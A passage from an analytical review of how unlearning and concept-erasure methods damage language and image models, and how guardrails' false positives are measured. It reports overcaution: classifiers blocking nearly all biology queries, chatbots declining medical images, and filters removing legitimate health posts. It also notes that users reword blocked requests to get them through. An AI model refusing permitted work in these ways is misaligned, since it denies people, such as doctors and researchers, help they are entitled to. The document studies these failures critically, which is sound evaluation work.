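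The table also shows that reducing harmful answers from 4% to zero halved the grades on keyword prompts. The forget set has 50 examples, so 4% is two answers. A developer who could tolerate those two answers, or block them with a guardrail, would have kept a much better model.

The general finding held with other judges and another training method. When Ko and colleagues applied LLMU to all of the model's weights instead of a small added set, using three random seeds and three judge models, grades on both kinds of prompt still fell while MT-Bench scores barely changed. But the average grade on keyword prompts after unlearning, 5.2 according to one judge, had a standard deviation of about 2 points across runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how badly a method will damage a particular model.

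### Repairing the holes

An obvious next step is to train the model on the questions it failed. Ko and colleagues tried this in two ways with LLMU.

First, they trained the finished model on the failures they had found. Training it towards good answers raised the keyword grade from 3.5 to 7.5, but the model went back to answering 10% of the harmful requests. Training it to match the original model's word probabilities worked about as well on the keyword prompts, but it brought back 90% of the harmful answers, which nearly undid the unlearning. A fresh search still found new failures in both cases, but the share of new searched prompts whose answers were complete nonsense (a grade of 1) fell from 89.4% to 65.5% with the first method and to 15.0% with the second.

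Their second approach was to start again from the original model with a better retain set. They replaced most of the TruthfulQA questions with 600 prompts found by search and 100 keyword prompts, then repeated the unlearning until no harmful answers remained. They then searched again and added the new failures to the next retain set. After the first round, the average grade on the 600 search prompts had only risen from 1.1 to 2.2, even though the model had just trained on them. Over three rounds, the keyword grade went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7. New searches kept finding prompts with an average grade of about 1.1.

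Ko and colleagues conclude that restoring lost knowledge either revives harmful content or opens new holes. The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion well, but the second half is less certain. The search returned grades near 1 even for a lightly damaged model, so it would probably have returned similar grades whether the repairs had closed most of the holes or none. The swings in the keyword grade could also be ordinary variation between runs. The number of questions the search tries before finding a failure would better measure progress.

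Failures used to train a repair are no longer a fair test of it, which is the same problem that made the TruthfulQA scores misleading. Of the 161 keyword prompts used to judge the repaired models, 100 had been in the retain set. A tester who plans to repair a model should first set aside some of the failures and never train on them.

### Holes in models that read images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar damage in models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers constructed their prompts rather than searching for them. GPT-4o extracted the form of each forget-set answer, such as a list of steps or the phrase "fill A with B", and reused it in a request about a harmless subject such as baking or gardening. The researchers checked the resulting 800 prompts by hand.

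The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MMVet is a general test of image understanding, and VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photos. The last column is the average grade out of 10 on the 800 prompts.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | MMVet | VizWiz | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.00% | 23.80 | 39.56 | 7.17 |
| KL-Min | 60.30% | 24.19 | 42.70 | 2.85 |
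| PO | 5.43% | 23.39 | 29.13 | 3.96 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 25.32 | 31.69 | 1.47 |
| SPAR | 0.00% | 25.38 | 37.90 | 7.07 |

RMU's MMVet score went up while its answers to the harmless prompts became almost useless. You and colleagues didn't select the prompts because they caused failures, so the drop to 1.47 is a fair average for this kind of request. It doesn't represent users' requests overall, because users rarely require an answer to include a phrase like "ignite from".

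Standard tests did detect some of the damage, although You et al. describe it as invisible to them. VizWiz scores fell by a fifth under RMU and by a quarter under PO, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know. Under NPO, the model scored zero on every standard test. KL-Min arguably had the worst result in the table, since it ruined many harmless answers and the model still answered 60% of harmful requests.

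SPAR, a method from You et al., tries to shield general sentence patterns from unlearning. It worked very well on LLaVA. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it preserved the quality of harmless answers, but the share of harmful requests answered rose from 17% to 80%. A test of answer quality alone would have missed this increase. You et al. suggest that SPAR misidentified the model's refusals as a general pattern and protected the model from the wrong thing.

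The prompts test patterns in text, so they can't show whether unlearning pictures of weapons makes a model worse at recognising kitchen knives or tools.

### Describing the difference in words

The methods so far look for bad answers, but *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for any systematic difference between two models, including changes in tone or opinion that a quality grade would miss.

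Their pipeline sorts a collection of prompts into groups by topic and has both models answer them. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a short description of how they differ. A second language model then sees this description and a new answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each model. If the description is accurate, the scores should separate the two models. The measure of separation is the AUC:

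$$\text{AUC}=P(\text{an answer from the original scores above one from the altered model})$$

An AUC of 0.5 means chance-level performance, and 1 means perfect separation. A description counts as validated only if its AUC is significantly above 0.5 after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

Pope and colleagues applied this method to a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model looked slightly damaged or undamaged depending on the prompts. On BOLD, which asks the model to finish sentences from Wikipedia about people, professions and beliefs, an average of 10 of the 50 descriptions passed. On TruthfulQA, an average of 0.67 of 15 passed, and on a set of questions about personality and values, none of 135 did. According to the validated descriptions, the altered model leaves blanks, gives people the wrong roles or offers vague stories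 in place of facts.

The damage on BOLD was mild, with a highest AUC of 0.644, and it depended on the scoring model. With either of two other models, only one or two descriptions passed across all three collections.

The zero out of 135 also needs some care. Suppose unlearning breaks a share *s* of the answers in one group, the scorer always recognises a broken answer, and it can't tell the other answers apart. Then

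$$\text{AUC}=s\times 1+(1-s)\times 0.5=0.5+\frac{s}{2}$$

With the 400 judgments per description that Pope and colleagues used, a single difference among 135 tests needs an AUC of about 0.598 to pass, which corresponds to an *s* of about 20%. Damage confined to one topic could therefore ruin one in ten answers on that topic and go unreported. Widespread damage is less likely to have been missed, because the average AUC across all the personality groups was 0.50.

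The pipeline is better at finding surprising changes than rare ones. In another test, Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about Tirana, Albania's capital. The edited model began to describe entertainers as political figures linked to Albania or the Soviet Union. A standard personality test showed almost no change, and few testers would have thought to check how the model described entertainers.

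*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) illustrates how much these methods depend on the prompts. It compares two ways of finding differences between models from their answers to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. In one, a language model reads the answers directly. In the other, the tester runs the answers through a separate model and compares which of its internal features they activate. The two were about equally accurate. But when one model had been trained to assume that its user was a woman, neither method detected this, because hardly any of the prompts brought it out. Kempf and colleagues point out that their accuracy scores cover only the differences a method reports, so they don't account for differences it missed.

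### Comparing internal features

A tester with access to a model's weights can look for damage without asking the model any questions. In *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the original and altered models on the same 200 million tokens of general text and recorded their internal activations. They trained a small network, called a crosscoder, to express both sets of activations using a shared list of about 100,000 features. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content, such as religious language. If a feature is much weaker in the altered model, the model may have lost something related to it. A language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and labels its topic.

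The method, MNEME, was tested on three models after RMU had removed hazardous knowledge from them. Its labels were 92% to 98% accurate in predicting which MMLU subjects were affected, compared with 47% for random guessing. This is promising because the method never saw the forget set. However, the predictions were scored against MMLU results, so the test can't show whether MNEME finds damage that MMLU misses, and finding such damage is the main reason to want such a method.

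The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how many subjects were undamaged. In a related test on a model trained to write insecure code, random guessing had a precision of 100%, which suggests that nearly every subject on the list counted as damaged. A method that named every subject would have done very well on that test.

Small losses may be especially hard to find this way. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, reports that standard crosscoders consistently miss the important features when fine-tuning changes a model only narrowly. A crosscoder learns to reproduce activations as accurately as possible, so it uses its capacity on features that appear often in both models. It tends to leave out a rare feature that has changed, because omitting it adds little to the error. The newer crosscoder trains directly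 on the difference between the models and found the relevant features in ten altered models, but none of these had undergone unlearning for safety.

Feature comparison also depends on how much of each topic appears in the text it runs on. General web text contains little about retroviruses or minority dialects, and Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that rare abilities may need extra text on the subject. A weakened feature is also only correlated with lost knowledge, so the tester still has to write questions on the feature's topic and ask both models to find out whether users would get worse answers.

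## Image systems: art styles, human bodies and medical pictures

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture appears. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which steer the picture through the generator's cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, two weight matrices turn a concept's vector *c* into a key and a value:

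$$k = W_k\,c, \qquad v = W_v\,c$$

The key determines which parts of the picture the concept affects, and the value determines what it adds there. The words "Van Gogh" produce thick brushstrokes because of the key and value that the model's key and value matrices compute from their vector. Every other word passes through the same matrices, so an edit aimed at Van Gogh can also change images in Cézanne's style.

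### Why neighbouring concepts move

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit these matrices directly. Their method, UCE, looks for new weights *W* that give each concept on an erase list *E* a replacement output *v\**, while keeping the old outputs for a preserve list *P*:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2$$

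An edit might replace the output for an artist's name with the output for the word "art". The problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes less than a minute.

The effect on neighbours is easiest to see in TIME, an earlier method that UCE generalises. TIME has no preserve list and only penalises large changes to the matrix, with a weight λ. If a developer used it to erase a single concept *c*, the output for any other concept *n* would change by

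$$(W-W_{\text{old}})\,n=\frac{c\cdot n}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\,\big(v^*-W_{\text{old}}\,c\big)$$

Setting *n* = *c* gives the change in the target itself. If the two vectors have the same length, the neighbour moves in the same direction as the target, and the distance it moves is the target's distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. If a painter's name had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with Van Gogh's, it would move 80% as far. A preserve list counteracts this, but only for neighbours the developer thought to include and those close to them.

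Whole generators are more complicated than one matrix, but experiments find a similar pattern. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) erased "nudity" from a model and compared 200 images per concept from before and after. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, fell most for "naked", "men", "women" and "person", and hardly changed for "bamboo" or "a photo". Erasing "garbage truck" mostly damaged boats, cars and buses.

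Many erasure methods try to limit damage by protecting one neutral prompt, such as "a photo". Bui and colleagues found that neutral prompts have middling sensitivity to erasure, so protecting them does little for the concepts most at risk. When they erased nudity, protecting "person" instead preserved other concepts much better.

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how erasing one concept affected others in a set of 25, drawn from five families such as dog breeds and musical instruments. They generated 500 images of each concept and checked them with an image classifier. After they erased the English springer, the model drew the other four dog breeds much less reliably, but its vehicles and most of its instruments and buildings were almost unaffected.

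The two exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the model drew less well after almost any erasure, including those of nudity and Taylor Swift. The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. In a newer version of Stable Diffusion, the exceptions were bell cotes and projectors. So content that a model has barely learned may be at risk even when it is far from the target. This could apply to little-known artists and rare diseases, though the study tested neither.

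### Scores that improve when content disappears

*Semantic Surgery*, which subtracts a concept from the prompt's representation, shows how little the usual COCO test reveals about such losses. After Xiong and colleagues used it to remove nudity, FID on COCO captions improved from 14.04 to 12.2, but the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.75. They describe this as an improvement in general image quality.

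If COCO's photographs contain almost no nudes, a generator that stops producing nudes can improve its FID without drawing anything better, because its images become more like COCO's. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) suggested this explanation in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* when their method, ESD, improved FID from 14.50 to 13.68. A model could therefore lose the ability to paint a reclining nude or draw an anatomical chart without its COCO FID getting worse.

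ESD trains the generator to avoid a concept, and a setting η controls how strongly. The table shows the results when Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and then asked the model for ten kinds of ordinary object, such as churches and golf balls.

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Drop in object accuracy | COCO FID (original 14.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
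| 10 | 92% | 34% | not reported |

At the weakest setting, FID improved even though the model got worse at drawing ordinary objects. The strongest setting removed only nine percentage points more nudity but did nearly five times as much damage.

*Semantic Surgery* leaves a prompt alone unless it detects an erased concept. After style erasure, it probably acted on almost none of the COCO captions, which would explain why its COCO scores didn't change. The scores did change after nudity removal, which implies that the method acted on some captions or the resulting pictures. Those cases would be a good place to look for damage.

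### Interference between artists

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly acts when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a picture regardless of the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in the style of other artists. They therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

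"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tested ESD-x on five modern artists or series with 13 participants. Participants saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the same artist had made another image. Other real works by the artist averaged 3.85, and the original model's imitations averaged 3.21. After erasure, the imitations averaged 1.12. Participants also saw pictures in the style of artists who had not been erased, and found ESD-x's more convincing than those from two rival methods. The researchers conclude that their method does not interfere with other styles, but this comparison only shows that it interferes less than the two rivals, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that it sometimes does interfere.

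In the same study, works by a different human artist with a similar style averaged 3.16, almost the same as the imitations. If viewers can barely tell two artists' styles apart, it will probably be hard to remove one without damaging the other.

### From 100 erased artists to 1,000

Developers who want to respect artists' wishes may have to erase hundreds of names. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on up to 1,000 artists and measured the results on COCO captions. LPIPS, in the last column, measures how different the edited model's picture looks from the original model's when both start from the same prompt and random noise.

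| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

UCE can reportedly erase up to 100 artists before image quality suffers. FID supports this, but by that point LPIPS had reached 0.30, almost two thirds of its value when the model had broken down completely. The pictures had changed a lot in ways that FID did not detect, though LPIPS doesn't measure whether the changes made them worse.

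The table also mixes the effect of erasing more artists with the effect of protecting fewer. In each run, the researchers put the rest of the 1,000 artists on the preserve list, so the model with 100 erasures had 900 protected artists and the model with 1,000 had none. Part of the collapse may be due to the missing protection, but the model had already collapsed at 500 erasures, when the other 500 artists were still on the list.

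UCE's good result at 100 artists also depends on the experiment. Xiong and colleagues cite a test with a different protocol, in which UCE had to erase 100 artists and retain another 100, and FID rose to 77.72. The next table shows that test's results for several methods. The first two columns give the CLIP score between each picture and the prompt "Image in the style of" followed by the artist's name.

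| Method | Erased artists | Retained artists | COCO CLIP score | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.63 | 28.90 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| *Semantic Surgery* | 20.75 | 28.84 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 29.51 | 12.71 |
| UCE | 21.35 | 26.32 | 19.17 | 77.72 |
| Receler | 23.25 | 23.17 | 30.24 | 16.55 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 29.52 | 15.19 |

ESD-x and MACE have almost the same CLIP score on COCO, but MACE left the styles of retained artists nearly intact, while ESD-x damaged them about as badly as the styles it was supposed to erase. UCE ruined the everyday scenes that COCO tests but did only moderate damage to the retained styles. A COCO score therefore can't replace a test on artists, whether the score is good or bad.

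*Semantic Surgery* did very well on this test, losing only 0.06 points on retained artists, and this time the comparison included the kind of content at risk. But the retained artists came from a general database and weren't chosen for their similarity to the erased ones, so an average over 100 artists could hide serious damage to the two or three closest.

### Testing the closest artists

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, chose related concepts on purpose. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts and four kinds of relationship:

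- objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of one category, such as goldfish and guppies
- things that people name together, such as the sun and moon

They erased each main concept from Stable Diffusion with five methods, then generated ten images for each of at least ten prompts per concept. CLIP classified the images, and the table shows the percentage in which it recognised the artist. The last two columns divide the loss on related concepts by the loss on the target, as the damage ratio does for unlearned language models. In both columns, 0 would mean perfectly selective erasure.

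| Method | Erased artist | Related artists | Ratio, artists | Ratio, look-alike objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.3 | 69.0 | – | – |
| UCE | 21.1 | 61.0 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| MACE | 20.2 | 49.2 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| ESD | 15.1 | 40.3 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5 | 27.4 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Receler | 8.7 | 22.8 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Every method did proportionally more damage to similar artists than to similar objects. A developer who tested an erasure method only on objects such as cats and tigers would therefore underestimate the damage to artists.

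UCE and MACE removed the target artists about equally well, but related artists lost 8 points under UCE and nearly 20 under MACE. MACE's extra loss of about 12 points is clearly collateral damage, because it came with no additional erasure. Receler erased the target artists more thoroughly than either method, and some of its larger loss may be due to that.

AdvUnlearn uses COCO prompts as its retain set. COCO's captions leave out artists' names by design, so the retain set doesn't directly protect related artists, and they lost 41.6 points. COCO would also be a poor final test for AdvUnlearn because the method has already trained on COCO prompts.

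Some features of the benchmark probably exaggerate the damage. For methods that need a replacement concept, Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt, but Bui and colleagues found that replacing a concept with a close relative, such as one spaniel with another, spares other concepts much more. Other features may hide damage. People checked the concepts beforehand and dropped those that generators consistently drew badly, and the study of oboes and bell cotes suggests that these are the most fragile.

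The artist results in the table also rely on a single automatic test, CLIP. It failed to recognise the related artist in 31% of the original model's pictures, so it is a rough measure of style. The researchers also published example pictures, including some in the style of Mary Cassatt that changed visibly after they erased Edgar Degas. A second automatic test, based on questions about what each picture shows, covered the erasure of Van Gogh and three animals. The average score for concepts that had not been erased fell from 77.6 to 74.3 under UCE and to 67.9 under MACE, but this average combines art with animals.

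### Pictures that are recognisable but worse

For objects, Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to score each picture for visible flaws and for beauty. After they erased "cat" with UCE, the flaw score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 (higher means fewer flaws) and the beauty score from 80.9 to 73.8. CLIP still recognised look-alike objects almost as often, at 82.7% on average compared with 85.0% before. A recognition test misses this sort of damage because a tiger with a misplaced leg is still recognisable as a tiger.

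Eleven people from the researchers' institution then compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that had not been erased. They preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them. They were closer to neutral on which picture matched its label better. Their judgments agree with the automatic scores, though the group was small.

Adding relatives of the target concept to the retain set helped somewhat. When the target was "cat", including tigers and panthers improved pictures of related animals, while including houses, elephants and boats did not prevent the distortions. But with more relatives in the retain set, cats began to reappear. Similarly, repairing knowledge holes in language models brought back some of the harmful answers.

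*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) replaced hand-picked related concepts with a hierarchy. Its benchmark, SEE, starts with 79 types of object from COCO in 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object and can include one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. Any of these attributes can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. The distance between "red car" and "small red wooden car" is two, because they differ in two attributes. The paper also measured distance by the similarity of CLIP's text vectors.

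The test covered six erasure methods, with four pictures generated per prompt. According to CLIP, the original model correctly drew the content that erasure was supposed to leave intact about 92% of the time. After erasure, the figure was 67% for UCE and between 53% and 58% for the other five methods. Three other vision models gave similar results. Accuracy was lowest for the concepts closest to the erased one. In one example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the six methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

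SEE also detects a subtler error, in which attributes move to the wrong object. After erasing "couch", Saha and colleagues asked for two objects at once, such as a blue couch and a potted plant, and checked whether the plant was blue. Attributes moved to the wrong object in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% after erasure. For example, one model with "bench" erased drew a wooden bird.

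All of SEE's objects come from COCO, so its large losses occur on the same everyday subjects that supposedly show quality is intact. But the size of these losses is hard to reconcile with other studies. In SEE, UCE lost 25 points across everything it should have kept, including objects far from the target, while in EraseBench it lost only 2 to 8 points on similar objects and artists. SEE's compound prompts may explain part of the difference, since they pair every object with every material and some of the results are strange, such as rubber pizza. The finding that damage is greatest nearest the target is therefore more reliable than the size of the losses.

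SEE leaves out COCO's "person" category and has no artists. It can't show what erasing nudity does to people.

### When the whole body counts as nudity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 ways of removing sexual, violent or frightening content. To test for excessive erasure, they ran a detector of exposed body parts on pictures from before and after nudity removal. For each kind of body part, they calculated the share of detections that disappeared:

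$$EP=\frac{N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

They then subtracted the share for feet, armpits and bellies from the share for breasts, genitals and buttocks:

$$GRD=EP_{\text{sexual}}-EP_{\text{other}}$$

A high value means the method concentrated on removing sexual parts, and a negative value means it removed feet and bellies more readily than breasts and genitals. The table shows some of the results beside each method's FID on COCO.

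| Method | GRD (points) | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, medium strength | 12.03 | 24.02 |
| ESD-x | 10.33 | 18.64 |
| AC | 8.14 | 19.26 |
| SLD, maximum strength | 3.81 | 33.43 |
| MACE | 3.46 | 51.24 |
| ESD-u | −0.30 | 17.77 |
| SalUn | −6.38 | 24.70 |

SalUn had the worst result of the 13 methods. It finds the weights that respond most to unsafe pictures and then retrains the model to associate the unwanted concept with safe ones. Chen and colleagues think that learning from unsafe pictures led the model to treat the entire human body as nudity, but they didn't test this by changing the training pictures. MACE also learns from unsafe pictures but had a positive GRD, so learning from them can't be the whole explanation. MACE uses masks to locate the unwanted features within each picture, which might explain the difference.

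None of this is visible in the COCO scores. SalUn's FID was almost the same as that of medium-strength SLD, the method with the best GRD. ESD-u had the best FID of all the methods but the second-lowest GRD.

GRD has a serious weakness, though. It falls towards zero as a method gets more thorough, because a method that removes every exposed part scores 100% on both of the rates being subtracted. As SLD's strength rose from medium to maximum, the share of all unsafe images it prevented rose from 58% to 92%, and its GRD fell from 12.03 to 3.81. A method that did nothing would also score zero, which is better than SalUn's score.

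The same calculation works on the detailed counts that Xiong and colleagues published for 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures. The table shows the percentage of the original model's detections that disappeared.

| Method | Breasts, genitals, buttocks | Bellies, armpits, feet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 45 | 19 | 26 |
| ESD-x | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| UCE | 84 | 73 | 11 |
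| MACE | 87 | 81 | 6 |
| ESD-u | 93 | 92 | 1 |
| *Semantic Surgery* | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers filtered sexual images out of the training data, was the most selective but removed the least. It is also a different model, so the filtering may not explain the whole difference.

Xiong and colleagues report that *Semantic Surgery* reduced detections of explicit content from 751 to one. But 387 of the original 751, just over half, were armpits, bellies or feet. A method could therefore improve its score on this measure by covering people's feet, even if it removed no explicit content.

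Some of those losses are expected when the intervention works. If a prompt produces a nude figure and the altered model dresses that figure, the clothes cover the belly too. Neither set of counts can separate this from real damage. To do that, a tester would need to prompt for subjects with harmless bare skin, such as a swimmer, a barefoot dancer or a baby in a bath, and check whether the altered model still draws them correctly.

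Figure painting needs a separate decision because the nudity itself is legitimate. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) points out that artists deliberately explore the ambiguity between artistic nudity and pornography. A developer may decide to accept losing artistic nudes to block pornography, but should then list them as an intended loss. Clothed portraits can't be on that list, and the CLIP results for "women" and "person" suggest that they need testing too.

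### Medical pictures from image generators

There is little controlled evidence on medical pictures. The erasure tests above use artists, animals, household objects and counts of exposed skin, so they give no error rate for diagrams of breast self-examination, surgical illustrations or pictures of skin disease. A breast-examination diagram shares vocabulary and appearance with the content that nudity erasure targets, so the results for neighbouring concepts make damage to such pictures plausible, but they don't show how large it would be.

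Any test would need results from the unaltered generator, which may already draw anatomy badly. *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models* found that 54% of pictures of nude men left out the genitals, often by cropping the figure at the waist, compared with 18% of pictures of nude women. When the models did draw genitals on men, they sometimes drew female ones or an unrealistic mixture of male and female.

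Somebody with medical training would have to judge whether a medical diagram is correct. A diagram can contain a breast and still put a lump or a lymph node in the wrong place. A count of body parts would miss that error, and CLIP would probably still give the diagram a good score.

### Medical photographs and moderation

Moderation systems judge pictures that people upload, so their errors differ from a generator's. A classifier may block an accurate photograph. The best-documented case here concerns an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms. According to the decision in CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law, the post contained eight photographs with labels such as "ripples", "clusters" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples. A machine-learning classifier trained to find nudity detected and removed the post.

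Facebook's rules allowed such pictures for breast cancer awareness. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in January 2021. The company had already restored the post, which it says it "removed in error".

In this case, the classifier correctly detected nipples in the photographs, but the policy also depended on the photographs' purpose, which the labels on them made clear. The Oversight Board therefore recommended that Meta improve its detection of text on images, tell users when a machine had enforced the rules, and let them appeal to a person in certain cases. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, updated in 2025, lists the recommendation on text among the board's proposals. A developer who tested the classifier on unlabelled clinical photographs would not find out whether it now took such labels into account.

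*The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had closed a father's account after its systems flagged photographs of his young son, taken for a doctor, as child abuse material. Those systems look for different content from a nudity filter, and a mistake has much worse consequences for the person involved.

These cases prove that such errors happen and show the harm they cause, but nobody can calculate a false positive rate from them without knowing how many medical photographs the same systems checked and allowed. Reported cases are also likely to be unusual, because most people whose pictures are removed don't reach an oversight board or a newspaper.

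*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* cites earlier findings that nudity classifiers make more false positives on women's bodies. If this holds for clinical photographs, breast examination would be one of the worst affected subjects. But the findings are about nudity classifiers in general and don't include a rate for medical pictures.

In May 2025, *An Exploratory Study* gave four chatbots 16 urological images that were public and did not identify patients. Gemini declined to interpret any of them, Copilot declined four, and ChatGPT and Grok answered every time.

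The refusal rates are very uncertain because each system was tested on only 16 images, with one attempt at each. Copilot's four refusals are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 52%, and the lack of refusals from ChatGPT and Grok is consistent with a true rate of up to about 17% for each. The study attributes the refusals to content moderation policies, but a rule against giving medical interpretations would produce the same result as a nudity filter. Asking the same question about a chest X-ray, which shows no nudity, would help to separate the two explanations. The products tested are also now a year and a half old.

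A filter may target gore or disturbing images as well as nudity, so it can also block pictures of skin disease and surgery. For example, one rule in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image guardrails that must follow changing rules, exempts medical illustrations, anatomical charts and health education material. Another lists skin ulceration, severe skin conditions and internal organs as triggers. A photograph of a leg ulcer in a nursing textbook fits both rules. A tester who checked only for nudity errors would miss this conflict, and could pass a guardrail that handles breast examination images correctly but blocks a dermatologist's pictures.

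## Evidence from deployed systems and their users

A company that runs a guardrail can log both allowed and blocked requests, so it knows the total number of requests, which press reports and oversight rulings lack. Its logs also contain inputs that few test authors would write, such as half-finished sentences, pasted lab reports and forty-message conversations.

A benchmark made of single questions would miss some errors that only appear in real use. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, explains that the safety classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memories, search results and attached files. Someone who asks for a summary of a document can therefore trigger a block without typing anything about biology.

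Logs only cover people who still use the product and the questions they still send it. Suppose 1,000 biologists each send ten research questions a week, and a new guardrail blocks every question. Half of the biologists leave, and the rest take half their questions to another chatbot. Weekly blocks fall from 10,000 to 2,500, which looks like a 75% improvement even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

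Other users reword the question until it gets through, and according to the help page, editing a message before retrying often works. The log then records one block and one success, but not the time lost or whether the reworded question was still the one the user wanted answered.

### Refusal rates for the constitutional classifiers

According to the 2025 paper on Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals was measured on traffic from the free and paid consumer versions of Claude. This traffic excludes businesses and laboratories that use the model through their own software, where specialist use may be more common.

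The paper on the 2026 successor gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. If both figures count only refusals that the guardrail caused, the rate fell by 87%.

Both rates are low enough that an ordinary customer would seldom notice the guardrail, which is useful to know and hard to learn from a benchmark. They are much less informative about chemists, because they do not reflect the first guardrail's high false positive rate on GPQA's chemistry questions. If a profession sends 0.1% of the traffic, a guardrail could refuse half of that profession's requests and still have an overall refusal rate of only 0.05%.

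### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. When a classifier flagged a request in the company's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead (Anthropic calls this a fallback) and the user saw a notice.

In its launch post, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and said that Fable would, for the time being, fall back for most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months later, said more plainly that the company had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", knowing that this would produce many false positives.

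These statements are compatible because few sessions involve biology. If almost every biology session caused a fallback, biology came up in at most about 5% of sessions. The estimate mostly measured how rarely people raised the blocked subjects.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, reports an even lower figure. With its classifiers active, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests sent through the API, the interface for software developers, and 0.49% on the claude.ai website. The requests covered 16 areas of the company's usage policy in seven languages. Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers, refused 0.03% through the API. So adding a guardrail that blocked nearly all biology did not raise the measured over-refusal rate. The test missed the damage, perhaps because it contained hardly any ordinary biology or because it did not count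 an answer from Opus as a refusal.

A user loses less from a fallback than from a refusal, and the system card allows a rough estimate of how much less. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9, so a doctor whose every question fell back to Opus 4.8 would have received answers that scored about nine points lower. On the general version of HealthBench, the difference was 3.4 points.

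### Sessions, requests and biology requests

The choice of unit can greatly change the reported rate. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 sessions with ten requests each, 2,000 sessions contain only biology requests, and the guardrail fires on any biology request it checks. According to the help page, the conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, so each of these sessions logs a single block.

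| What the company counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Requests that set off a block | 0.2% |
| Sessions with at least one block | 2% |
| Requests answered by the weaker model | 2% |
| Biology requests answered by the weaker model | 100% |

All four rates are for the same week on the same service. The first looks best, and it is low partly because the early block made later blocks unnecessary.

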